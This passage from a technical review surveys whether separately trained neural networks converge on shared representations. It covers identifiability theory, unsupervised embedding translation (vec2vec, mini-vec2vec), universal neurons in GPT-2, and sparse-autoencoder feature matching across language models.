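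It also requires the outputs to be exactly equal, which never happens in practice. Huh and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2018 as showing that models with similar outputs have similar activations. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the activations can be dissimilar even when the outputs have a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. The divergence weights each outcome by its probability, so answers to which both models assign very low probability hardly affect it.

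Nielsen and colleagues give a counterexample with two classifiers that arrange the same clusters of classes around a circle, but in different orders. If both classifiers are very confident, they give nearly all the probability to the same label for every input. Their outputs are then almost equal, yet no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. When Nielsen and colleagues made the classifiers increasingly confident in a simulation, the divergence between their outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while a correlation score that equals 1 for linearly related representations stayed at about 0.001 or below.

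The researchers also found reordered clusters in networks trained on CIFAR-10. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one network, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their correlation score was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because the divergence between their outputs was not small, at 1.1. The researchers had also limited the representation to two dimensions, where ten clusters almost have to line up around a circle. Real networks have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so every cluster can be near several others.

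Nielsen and colleagues then defined a stricter distance between outputs, which also counts differences in the log-probabilities of unlikely answers. If this distance is small enough, one network's representations must be approximately a linear transformation of the other's. The CIFAR-10 networks' outputs were too far apart for this guarantee to apply. The guarantee's practical value for language models is also uncertain, because usually only a few next words are plausible and training provides little information about the relative probabilities of the rest.

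### What the training procedure decides

If the task doesn't determine V, the training procedure still may. The smallest example is a network that multiplies its input by one weight, w₁, and then by another, w₂, and should output the original input. Any two weights whose product is 1 solve this task perfectly. Under gradient flow, which is training in infinitely small steps, the difference w₁² − w₂² never changes, so a network that starts at (w₁, w₂) = (3, 0) ends near (3.02, 0.33), and one that starts at (0.1, 0.1) ends at (1, 1).

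With one weight per layer, this only changes the scale of the representation. With many neurons, each direction can be scaled by a different factor, so the representations from two runs may be stretched unevenly and in different ways. Shi and colleagues proved this for a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input and reconstructs it using only matrix multiplication. Under gradient flow, the starting weights determine how much the representation is stretched, so two runs that start differently almost surely have a CKA below 1, however much data they are trained on.

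In experiments using gradient descent without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs matched on neighbours, distances or CKA at any training set size, and none of 500 pairs did in the infinite-data limit. With weight decay, pairs reliably matched on all three measures when trained on at least 4,096 examples. Starting from very small weights had the same effect, as did forcing the two halves of the network to share weights.

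Real training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes larger steps based on small random batches of examples. Ziyin and Chuang explain how this can favour one solution. To a first approximation, SGD minimises the loss plus a small multiple of the average squared gradient, which measures how strongly single examples affect the weight updates. In the two-weight network with noisy targets, this extra term is proportional to w₁² + w₂². That sum is 2 at (1, 1) but 9.2 at (3.02, 0.33), so SGD drifts towards (1, 1) wherever it starts.

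Deep linear networks consist of many such layers with full matrices. Suppose two of these networks have different depths and widths, and each receives its own invertible linear transformation of the same inputs. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) first proved that at any minimum of the combined objective, every layer of one network has the same representation as every layer of the other, up to rotation and scaling. Almost all perfect solutions to the task lack this property, so the agreement comes entirely from SGD's bias toward particular solutions.

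Ziyin and Chuang conclude that none of the three pressures is the cause. The networks learn only one task, and all the solutions compute the same function, so neither capacity nor simplicity can favor one solution over another. Whether this rules out simplicity depends on how it is defined. Huh and colleagues include the implicit effects of training in their simplicity bias, and a preference for small gradients could be one of those effects.

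The proof also shows how fragile perfect agreement is. Ziyin and Chuang list six things that break it:

- weight decay;
- gradient flow;
- different transformations of the targets;
- training that stops short of the best solution;
- input features that only one of the networks receives;
- a solution so sharply curved that SGD's steps are too large to settle there.

The condition on targets matters most when comparing image models with language models. The theorem allows two networks to have different inputs, but they must learn the same outputs. A language model learns to predict tokens, while an image model typically learns to classify photographs or to match altered copies of the same photograph. The theorem therefore doesn't cover comparisons between image and language models, which made the Platonic hypothesis famous. The inputs are a further obstacle, because pictures and captions each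 contain information that the other lacks.

Weight decay helps networks learn the same representation in one theorem and hinders them in the other, but the results are compatible because the theorems make different assumptions about the input. Shi and colleagues compared runs that received the same kind of input, and weight decay made them converge on the same stretching. Ziyin and Chuang gave the two networks different transformations of the input, and weight decay left traces of those transformations in every layer except the last.

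Shi and colleagues also tested their predictions on nonlinear networks, trained on up to 250,000 small images, and several predictions failed. At the largest size, all 96 pairs of runs without weight decay agreed on neighbours in the network's final nine coordinates, though they had been predicted not to do so reliably. With weight decay, all 96 pairs also agreed on distances. Starting from small weights helped less than predicted. Neighbours seem to be more robust in real networks than the linear theory suggests, consistent with the wider finding that neighbour scores show the clearest convergence. However, these runs shared their architecture and type of data, so they are weak evidence about agreement between modalities.

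### Objects and their attributes

Bangachev and colleagues propose that models agree because they all record which attributes an object has. On their account, a model represents an input X as

f(X) = A (Z ⊙ M) + noise

Z is a list of zeros and ones that marks which attributes X has, such as fur or wheels. M gives the strength of each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the directions that represent the attributes. Only Z is the same in every model, since A and M depend on the model's design and training. The noise shrinks as the model learns more about X.

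Two inputs that share many attributes will then lie close together in any good model if the noise is small and the attribute directions are nearly at right angles. The exact distances depend on M, so they can differ between models. This would explain why models agree more on which inputs are neighbours than on geometry. It would also explain why stronger models agree more, since more or better data leaves less noise.

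To test the idea, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a variety of models. The sparse features often agreed more across modalities than the original activations did. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common English words than about rare ones. The disagreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as expected if it came from having too few examples. But common words also differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being shorter and more likely to be a single token.

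The account is more specific than the three pressures and fits more of the evidence. But it assumes that Z depends only on the input, so it doesn't explain why a model trained on pixels and a model trained on text should pick out the same attributes. The natural abstraction hypothesis, that the world itself favours certain concepts, would explain this if it is true. The multitask pressure might also explain it, if the same attributes are useful for most tasks.

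### Equal behaviour, different internals

Kumar and colleagues doubt that good performance indicates good internal structure. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), they propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations", in which the network handles one concept in several disconnected places (fractured) and behaviours that should be independent affect each other (entangled). They use the term "representational optimism" for the opposite belief, that representations improve as networks grow, and cite the Platonic hypothesis as an example.

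Suppose one network draws faces using a single number that closes both eyes, while another has a separate number for each eye. If every training picture shows both eyes open or both eyes closed, the two networks draw the same faces. But changing one of these numbers closes both eyes in the first network's face and only one eye in the second's. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such representations as equivalent on observed data but not under intervention.

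This hypothesis is compatible with convergence, because networks trained in similar ways could all be fractured in similar ways. But it challenges the further claim that the shared representation reflects the structure of reality. The usual similarity scores would not show whether a network is fractured. As long as the two eye numbers always match, using them in place of a single number only doubles every inner product, so the two networks' representations of the eyes have the same neighbours and a CKA of 1. To find the difference, researchers would have to change one of the two numbers and look at the face.

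## Can one model's representation be translated into another's without matched examples?

Researchers need matched examples, such as pictures with their captions, to compute a similarity score between two models. In a stricter test, a program gets one set of vectors from each model and must find a map from one space to the other without being told which vectors describe the same input.

If two models' sets of points have the same shape, the distances between points can be enough to match them. Suppose one model places a dog and a cat 1 unit apart, the cat and a bus 3 units apart, and the dog and the bus 3.5 units apart. A second model has three unlabelled points, with p and q 3.5 units apart, p and r 3 units apart, and q and r 1 unit apart. The distances match only if q is the dog, r is the cat and p is the bus. But if the dog and the cat were equally far from the bus, swapping them would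 change no distance, so the distances would not show which point was the dog and which was the cat.

Two models' representations can score above chance on mutual kNN even when they are only slightly similar. Translating between them without matched examples requires enough similarity that the correct matching fits better than the incorrect ones.

### Anchors as landmarks

Moschella and colleagues came close to this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022). They choose K inputs, called anchors, and describe every other input x by its cosine similarity to each of them:

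r(x) = [cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(a_K))]

Rotating or uniformly scaling the space changes f(x) but not the cosines. Two models that differ only in these ways therefore produce the same list of cosines for x, so a network trained on one model's lists also works on the other's without further training. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes stitching networks together this way across random seeds, architectures and languages.

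Anchors are still matched examples, however. Someone has to supply the same K inputs for both models to process, or translations of the same sentences if the models use different languages.

### How vec2vec works

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings between models without any matched pairs. A text embedding is a single vector that represents a whole passage and lets a search engine find passages with similar meanings. They imagined an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings from an unknown model and can run only a different model.

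Their method, vec2vec, trains several small networks together. An input adapter A₁ carries embeddings from model 1 into a shared space, a common network T processes them there, and an output adapter B₂ carries them into the space of model 2. Model 2 has its own input adapter A₂, and model 1 its own output adapter B₁. Translation from model 1 to model 2, and reconstruction within model 1, are then

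F₁ = B₂ ∘ T ∘ A₁ and R₁ = B₁ ∘ T ∘ A₁

Training combines four requirements:

- Adversarial loss: extra networks learn to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, while the translator learns to make them indistinguishable. The same contest takes place in the shared space.
- Reconstruction: R₁ should return each embedding unchanged.
- Cycle consistency: translating an embedding to the other space and back should also return it unchanged.
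- Vector space preservation: translation should keep the relations between pairs of embeddings.

The adversarial loss alone would allow a translator to send passages about dogs to where passages about buses belong, as long as the translated embeddings as a group resembled the target model's. Cycle consistency would not rule this out, because the return trip could undo the swap. Vector space preservation penalizes such swaps because they change the relations between pairs of embeddings. When Jha and colleagues removed either cycle consistency or vector space preservation from one translator, its accuracy fell from 91% to zero.

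They trained each translator on two sets of a million short passages, with no passages in common, from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. They then translated the embeddings of 65,536 other passages, in batches of 8,192, and checked whether the true embedding nearest to each translation in the batch came from the same passage. Top-1 accuracy is the share of translations for which it did, and a random guess would be right once in 8,192 tries.

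| Kind of pair | Top-1 accuracy | Cosine similarity to the true embedding | Top-1 accuracy with no translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different base models | 0.82–1.00 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.00 |
| Same base model | 0.99–1.00 | 0.78–0.92 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Text-only model to CLIP | 0.00–0.35 | 0.62–0.78 | Not applicable |
| CLIP to text-only model | 0.00–0.72 | 0.67–0.75 | Not applicable |

A base model is the older network that developers adapted to produce embeddings. E5, GTE and Stella all come from BERT, and their embeddings match almost perfectly without translation. Presumably the later training left much of BERT's coordinate system in place, so these pairs provide little evidence of independent convergence. That evidence comes from the first row, where the untranslated embeddings are useless for matching but the translated ones are usually matched correctly. Translation also worked between GTE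 and a 4-billion-parameter model built on Qwen3, with 88% and 92% accuracy in the two directions, although each batch held only 1,024 passages.

Cosine similarity is a poor measure of how well a translation worked. vec2vec translated embeddings from GTR (based on T5) to E5 with a cosine of 0.83 and an accuracy of 84%. A competing method based on optimal transport reached the same cosine with an accuracy of zero. All the embeddings from one model share a large common component, so even the wrong embedding can point in nearly the right direction.

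Jha and colleagues call the idea behind their method the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, networks with the same objective and modality, but different data and architectures, converge on a universal space, and a program can learn to translate between their representations without matched examples. This is stronger than the original hypothesis because it requires a working translator, but narrower because it does not apply to an image model paired with a text model.

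### A rotation is nearly enough

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial training with a linear map. The method first subtracts each model's average embedding and scales all the embeddings to the same length. It then sorts each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and looks for the matching π of clusters that makes the two tables of similarities between cluster centres, Sᴬ and Sᴮ, agree best:

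maximise Σᵢⱼ Sᴬ(i, j) · Sᴮ(π(i), π(j))

This is the dog, cat and bus puzzle with 20 points and inexact distances. A single attempt is unreliable, so the program makes 30 and combines the results. It uses the matched cluster centres as anchors to compute relative representations, so nobody has to supply matched pairs. It then pairs each embedding with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in the other space and fits the best rotation or reflection. It repeatedly applies the resulting map, finds new neighbours and fits again. The program averages the successive maps, so the final one is close to a rotation but not exactly one.

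On the same five text-only models, mini-vec2vec reached an accuracy of 96% to 100% in every direction. It used 60,000 passages and took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec took one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar saw it fail only between GTR and GTE, where accuracy sometimes dropped to about 90%. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) used it in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* to match brain recordings from eight people.

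The success of such a simple map implies that these models differ largely in how their spaces are oriented. Because a rotation preserves distances, the agreement goes further than the shared neighbours of the Aristotelian hypothesis. But the agreement is far from exact. With the common component removed, the cosine between translated and true embeddings averaged only 0.49 to 0.71. At a cosine of 0.5, the translation accounts for a quarter of the true embedding's squared length. That is still enough to pick out the right passage, because unrelated vectors in hundreds of dimensions usually have cosines near zero.

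These results also don't show that agreement grows with size. Neither study compared smaller and larger versions of the same model, and the text-only models, apart from the Qwen model, are small by current standards, with between 109 and 278 million parameters.

### Where translation breaks down

Jha and colleagues applied their translators, without retraining, to tweets and hospital records. Accuracy on 800 tweets stayed at 80% or more for all but one of the 20 pairings. On 8,192 hospital records, accuracy fell to between 1% and 60% for pairings with different base models. Some of the drop may reflect how similar medical records are to one another, but that cannot explain all of it. From GTE to E5, 98% of the records matched without translation and only 54% matched with it, so the translator had evidently learned something specific to its training passages.

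Training was also unreliable. Only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed when the two models had different base models, compared with 14 of 15 when they shared one. Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs for their main results, but an attacker without matched texts would need another way to recognise a good run. Accuracy also depended on the amount of data. For translation from GTE to GTR, it was 92% with a million GTE embeddings, 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000.

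Both methods also assume that the two sets of texts come from the same distribution. Jha and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the language, and they trained only on English passages. Their results therefore do not show whether a program could align a collection of English texts with a collection of Finnish ones.

### Matching pictures to words

A test with CLIP gives a first indication of how much harder it is to translate between modalities than within one. Jha and colleagues translated caption embeddings from Granite, a text-only model, into CLIP's space and searched 5,000 pictures for the match. The right picture was among the top 16 results 23% of the time, compared with 75% for CLIP's own caption embeddings and 0.3% by chance. But CLIP had been trained on matched pictures and captions, so only the step from Granite to CLIP's text embeddings was done without matched examples.

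Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match models that had not been trained on paired images and text, along with some that had. They averaged an image model's representations over all the pictures in each class, and a language model's over several phrases that named the class. Using only the distances between these averages within each model, they then looked for the matching of classes that made the two sets of distances agree best.

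Ten classes allow 3,628,800 matchings, few enough to check every one. With the image model DINOv2, the best result was 80% of classes matched correctly on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, which has the same classes but different pictures, compared with 10% expected by chance. How an image model was trained mattered more than its size, which fits poorly with the idea that scale drives convergence.

The signal is also fragile. In one comparison, the best-fitting matching was correct every time, but a standard solver found matchings that fitted the distances fairly well and paired only 38% of the classes correctly on average.

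The researchers then used the correct matches to select subsets of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 (100 classes each) in which image and text distances agreed best. Accuracy was high on some subsets of fewer than 40 classes and fell as the subsets grew. Favourable groups of classes therefore exist, but selecting them this way requires knowing the correct matches. Schnaus and colleagues conclude that existing models do not allow blind matching of arbitrary images and words.

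Even the ten-class test uses labels to group the pictures before averaging. When the researchers let a clustering program form the groups instead, their best system classified 51% of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, well above chance, using the list of class names but no labelled pictures.

### One rotation for images and text

*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of CLIP trained on different data, as well as CLIP with SigLIP and CLIP with FLAVA. Each model has an image encoder and a text encoder that were trained together on matching images and texts.

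The researchers ran the same pictures through both models and used these matched examples to fit the best rotation or reflection Q between the image embeddings. They then applied the same Q to the text embeddings, without fitting it on any text. For pictures of cats and dogs, the cosine between corresponding image embeddings rose from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9, and the text embeddings also moved much closer together. The transfer to text was not guaranteed, because these models keep images and texts in separate regions of the space, and a map that fits one region could fail in the other. More flexible maps fitted the images better but transferred worse to text.

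Linear identifiability helps explain why one map can work for both image and text embeddings, with a few varied texts taking the place of the tokens. If the two models agree on how well every picture fits each of these texts, a single linear map carries one model's image embeddings to the other's. All embeddings have length 1, so the map must preserve the length of every image embedding. If the pictures are varied enough, only a rotation or reflection does this. With enough pictures as anchors, the same map must also carry one model's text embeddings to the other's. In practice the models agree only approximately, and Gupta and colleagues prove that the result then holds approximately.

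A map fitted on 10 to 15 breeds worked nearly as well on the remaining breeds, and a map fitted on pets also worked on Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects. But the tests mostly concern classes, and Gupta and colleagues say they have not established gains for fine-grained retrieval. All the models learned from pictures paired with text, so the result does not show that separate image and language models would share a map.

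Koepke and colleagues object that blind matching, vec2vec and the orthogonal maps all succeed only in restricted settings, such as CIFAR-100, and do not scale to real collections of images and text. The objection is convincing for blind matching, because averaging over a class removes the detail on which image and language models disagree, and accuracy falls as the number of classes grows. The objection is weaker against vec2vec, which distinguishes thousands of individual passages. But that success is within text, where models already agree closely, so it does not answer their doubts about images and language.

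### Final embeddings and inner layers

Developers train text embedding models to place passages with similar meanings close together in the final output. A large language model such as GPT-2 is trained only to predict the next token, which does not directly set the distances between vectors in its middle layers. Two embedding models may therefore share a geometry because their developers trained them to produce it, while their earlier layers differ.

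The Qwen result narrows this gap a little, because that embedding model began as a language model. But its developers retrained it to produce embeddings, and vec2vec translated only its final output. A direct test would apply the same procedure to the inner layers of two language models, using unmatched texts.

People who study a model's internals rarely need to translate without matched examples. If they can read both models' activations, they can run the same texts through each and fit a map from the resulting pairs. They would also try to transfer probes between models this way. For them, translation without matched examples is useful as evidence about shared geometry. That evidence concerns whole vectors, so a map good enough to identify a passage among thousands could still lose a feature that contributes little to a vector's length.

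## Do separately trained models contain the same features?

Olah and colleagues proposed in *Zoom In* (2020) that separately trained models contain the same features. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues summarise the earlier paper's three speculative claims: features are the basic units of a network, weights connect them into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in many different models.

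If the third claim, universality, is largely true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of circuits and consult it whenever they study a new model. If every model is different, detailed work on one model is less worthwhile, and automating the search for features makes more sense.

### Shared neurons

The simplest test is to look for individual neurons that respond to the same inputs in different models. Li and colleagues did this with four image classifiers in 2015. In *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), Dravid and colleagues searched a collection of vision models for matching units. Gurnee and colleagues cite that paper as a sign that many interpretable neurons recur across vision models.

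Gurnee and colleagues ran the test on language models, using five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that differed only in their random seeds. They fed each version the same 100 million tokens of text. For every neuron in the first version, they then found the most correlated neuron in each of the others.

A high correlation doesn't show that individual neurons match, because two layers with similar information will have some similar neurons anyway. The researchers therefore repeated the search after mixing the neurons of each layer with a random matrix that acts roughly like a rotation. Mixing keeps the layer's information but removes any special role of single neurons. Their score is

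excess correlation = average over models of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixed neurons)

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. Just over 1% of neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2 met this threshold (1,253 of 98,304), compared with 4.16% in the small GPT-2 and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. These figures are close to the best case, since the models in each comparison shared a design and training data. They conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for studying most of a network's behaviour.

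The universal neurons were usually easy to describe. Many responded to one word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that responded to the letter and to tokens starting with it. Others responded to a comma in the previous token, to plurals, or to places in Canada.

These neurons also appear to be important to the models' predictions. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five small GPT-2 models through training and found that the share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000. Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. Taken literally, the second result means a model hardly needs about 94% of its neurons, which is surprising enough that other groups should check it.

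### Matching the features of sparse autoencoders

A feature may lie along a direction that combines neurons, as in the fur-and-wheels example, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated features. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and compare the features the SAEs find. They run the same text through both models, record how strongly each feature is active at each token, and pair each feature in one model with the most correlated feature in the other.

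*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used this method to compare two language models with different designs. Pythia-160M is a Transformer, the most common design, in which each token can draw directly on earlier tokens. Mamba instead keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token. The two models were similar in size, were trained on the same data and split text into the same tokens.

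The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features on every layer of Pythia and Mamba. They then used a million tokens of text to search all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia feature. They made the same comparison between two Pythia models with different random seeds, and between two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

| What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
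| SAE training only | 0.81 |
| Model's random seed, and SAE training | 0.76 |
| Architecture, and SAE training | 0.74 |

More than 30% of the Pythia features had a match in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. Neurons, unlike SAE features, showed almost no similarity between the two models. The architecture seems to matter surprisingly little, although Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, which gave the search twice as many candidate matches.

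The best matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features with more complex meanings usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two features responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples. The closest matches are the least informative about convergence, because two models that receive the same tokens could easily both represent the current token.

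Wang and colleagues also found some similarity between the models' circuits. Both models have an induction circuit, which continues a repeated pattern by finding what followed the same token earlier in the text. But Mamba often stores information about a token at the next token's position, so the circuits work slightly differently.

### Different features from the same model

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, most of the gap from a perfect correlation appears even when both SAEs are trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) studied this problem directly in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the SAEs' random starting weights differed.

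Each SAE feature has an encoder direction, which detects it in the model's activations, and a decoder direction, which adds it back when the SAE reconstructs them. Paulo and Belrose found the one-to-one pairing of features between two SAEs with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

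The SAEs trained on the Pythia layer shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched features had good descriptions, although shared features were easier to describe on average. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the closest feature in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. A single SAE can therefore miss features that people would recognise as meaningful.

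Paulo and Belrose explain that an SAE's training objective has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. For example, an SAE with room for two dog features might divide dogs by breed or by setting, and either division could rebuild the activations about equally well. They suggest treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide the activation space rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

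This makes it hard to interpret a mismatch between two models. Two models with exactly the same activations for every input would contain the same features by any definition, but their SAEs could still share only 42%. If researchers found a 42% overlap between two different models, they couldn't conclude that the other 58% of the features were specific to one model. They would first have to measure the overlap between two SAEs trained on the same model.

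*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) provides such a control. For SAEs trained on different language models of about a billion parameters, the median best correlation between features was 0.45. For two SAEs trained on the same model, it was 0.77, though only one such pair was tested. Much of the mismatch in this comparison must therefore come from something other than the SAE's random seed.

The gap between models is much wider here than in the study by Wang and colleagues, where the averages were 0.81 and 0.74. This may be partly because Ognev and colleagues used models from four developers, with different training data and tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens), and compared one layer per model instead of searching all the layers.

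### Can better methods solve the seed problem?

The overlap between seeds depends partly on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. An older type, which instead penalises the total strength of all active features, gave more consistent results across seeds. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of the older type's features were shared, though with smaller dictionaries. Overlap also rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries.

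Using the same seed can also make features look more alike than they are. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using SAEs released by Google DeepMind. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that all these SAEs started from the same seed, and they think the matches probably depended on it.

Another response is to compare how the features are arranged. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, propose that two models can have similar relations among their features even if the individual features differ. For example, the features for two emotions might point in similar directions to each other within each model, while a feature for a disease points elsewhere.

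Lan and colleagues paired features from different models by their activations on the same text. They compared the directions of the paired features using representational similarity analysis and a measure based on how well a linear map relates the two sets. They calculated the same scores for random pairings as a baseline. They report high similarity between the middle layers of several pairs of models, including the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

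But these scores describe a selected group of features. The researchers removed pairs that mainly responded to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only those whose strongest tokens shared at least one word. This filtering raised the scores significantly. It is a reasonable way to remove bad matches, but the resulting scores don't measure what fraction of all features the models share.

### One dictionary for several models

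Instead of training separate SAEs and matching them afterwards, researchers can train a single dictionary on several models at once. Feature 500 then has the same number in every model, but each model has its own direction for it. Ognev and colleagues compare their own method, SharedSAE, with three earlier ones:

- **Crosscoders**, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, combine the activations of several models to choose one set of active features and then rebuild each model's activations from it. A feature is specific to one model if its direction is long there and close to zero in the others. Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find what changed when a developer fine-tuned a model.
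- **Universal Sparse Autoencoders (USAE)**, from Thasarathan and colleagues (2025), pick one model at random for each batch of inputs. That model's activations determine the active features, from which the method rebuilds the activations of all the models.
- **SPARC**, from Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues (2026), adds up the feature strengths from all the models and keeps the features with the highest totals. It also trains each model's features to rebuild the other models' activations.

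SharedSAE works much like SPARC, with two main changes. It scales each model's feature strengths before adding them, so that a model with large activations doesn't dominate the choice of features. In half the training steps, it selects the features using only one randomly chosen model, which lets researchers later use the dictionary with a single model. Different tokenisers may also split the same text differently, with one treating "1989" as a single token and another splitting it into "198" and "9". SharedSAE therefore compares the models only at points where they have processed the same stretch of text.

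Ognev and colleagues trained these methods on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. For USAE, SPARC and SharedSAE, they then selected 128 active features separately for each model at every token, from a dictionary of 32,768, and counted how many were selected for all four models.

| Method | Share of variance explained | Features selected by all four models, out of 128 | Median correlation per feature |
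|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.83 | – | 0.43 |
| Crosscoder | 0.57 | – | – |
| USAE | 0.76 | 49.5 | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.61 | 49.2 | 0.00 |
| SharedSAE | 0.80 | 58.9 | 0.79 |

The first column shows how well each method rebuilds one model's activations from that model alone. The USAE and SPARC figures in the other columns come from shorter training runs, so they may be somewhat low.

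USAE and SPARC have a median correlation of zero, even though the four models agree on more than a third of the active features at a typical token. The figures differ because the median counts each feature once, while the per-token figure counts a feature every time a model uses it. Most features in a dictionary are rare, but common features make up most of the selections at any token. In SPARC, the models agree well on a core of about 7,600 frequently used features and show no measurable agreement on the rest.

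For SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues also counted how many of the four models used each feature, meaning that the model selected it for at least 0.1% of tokens. At least one model used 13,570 of the dictionary's features. Of these, all four models used 79%, two or three used 12%, and only one used 8%.

Some features that seem specific to one model also appear in others. Of 1,397 features that only one model appeared to use in a sample of 20,000 tokens, just 305 still looked specific in a sample of 100,000. The researchers then examined 66 apparently specific features with little or no measurable correlation between models. When they stopped limiting each model to its top 128 features, 41 of the 66 also responded in the other models. Only 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in just one model.

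### Can joint training create the sharing?

Joint training can produce at least some of the agreement that these methods report. SharedSAE's training rewards each model's encoder, the part that detects features, for selecting the same features as the other encoders and giving them similar relative strengths. Ognev and colleagues use both of these, along with a third measure, as evidence of sharing. The encoder can also learn to detect any property present in the activations, even if the model itself doesn't use it.

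This effect was substantial in an experiment with less training data. When the researchers stopped rewarding features for rebuilding other models' activations, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. The overlap between the 50 tokens that most strongly activated a feature in each model fell from 20 to 10. Training still made all the models use one common selection of features, which may have produced some of the remaining agreement.

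Another test used artificial data with 512 known concepts and three simulated models. The shared dictionary recovered the concepts as well as separately matched dictionaries did, but recovery collapsed in a control where the models had no concepts in common. This suggests that the method can't make unrelated models look alike without an obvious loss of quality, though real models are far more complicated.

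Properties that the training doesn't directly reward are more convincing evidence. One is the arrangement of feature directions, which Lan and colleagues had also studied. Ognev and colleagues found an RSA score of 0.31 between the models' feature directions, compared with zero after shuffling. The measure based on linear maps gave a score of 0.34, compared with 0.17 after shuffling. Both results are above chance but much weaker than the 0.79 correlation between activations.

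Training doesn't directly reward the meaning of the features either. The researchers had a language model describe 100 features, then scored how clearly each description picked out the feature in each of the four models. Only about 17% of the cases passed the test for a clear description in at least one model, but those descriptions had an average clarity of 0.85 out of 1 across all four. So when a shared feature has a clear meaning, it often has that meaning in several models.

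Researchers can also add a new model without changing the existing features. Ognev and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and trained only a new encoder and decoder (the part that rebuilds activations) for Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture from the original four models. By itself, the new model reached 97% of the reconstruction quality of its separate SAE. This shows that the existing features can describe a model that wasn't used to choose them. But the new encoder was trained to fit those features, so the test doesn't show that Qwen3.5 would have arrived at the same ones on its own.

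Two models can share a feature but use it differently. Ognev and colleagues scored how closely each feature was related to a model's input and to its output. Between pairs of models, the input scores had an average correlation of 0.52 and the output scores 0.48. They conclude that the models have more in common in their features than in the computations that use them.

### Does the shared fraction grow with model size?

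None of these studies finds that larger models share a greater fraction of their features. In the neuron study, 4.16% of neurons were universal in the small GPT-2, compared with just over 1% in the medium one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the fraction may fall as models grow, but they leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is only slightly larger than the small GPT-2, yet its share was close to the medium model's.

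Lan and colleagues included models with up to 9 billion parameters, but the pairs they compared also differed in model family and in the SAEs used. Ognev and colleagues studied only models of about 1 to 2 billion parameters and say that larger ones remain untested. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred SAEs between smaller and larger models of the same family with partial success. This suggests that the models share some features, but doesn't show whether sharing increases with size.

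The seed problem makes such a trend especially hard to measure. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds overlapped less when the model or the dictionary was larger. Researchers usually give larger models larger dictionaries, so the measured overlap between two models could fall with size even if the models shared more features.

A fair test would use several sizes of one architecture, with more than one random seed at each size. Researchers would also need to train at least two SAEs on each model to measure how much of the mismatch at that size comes from the SAEs.

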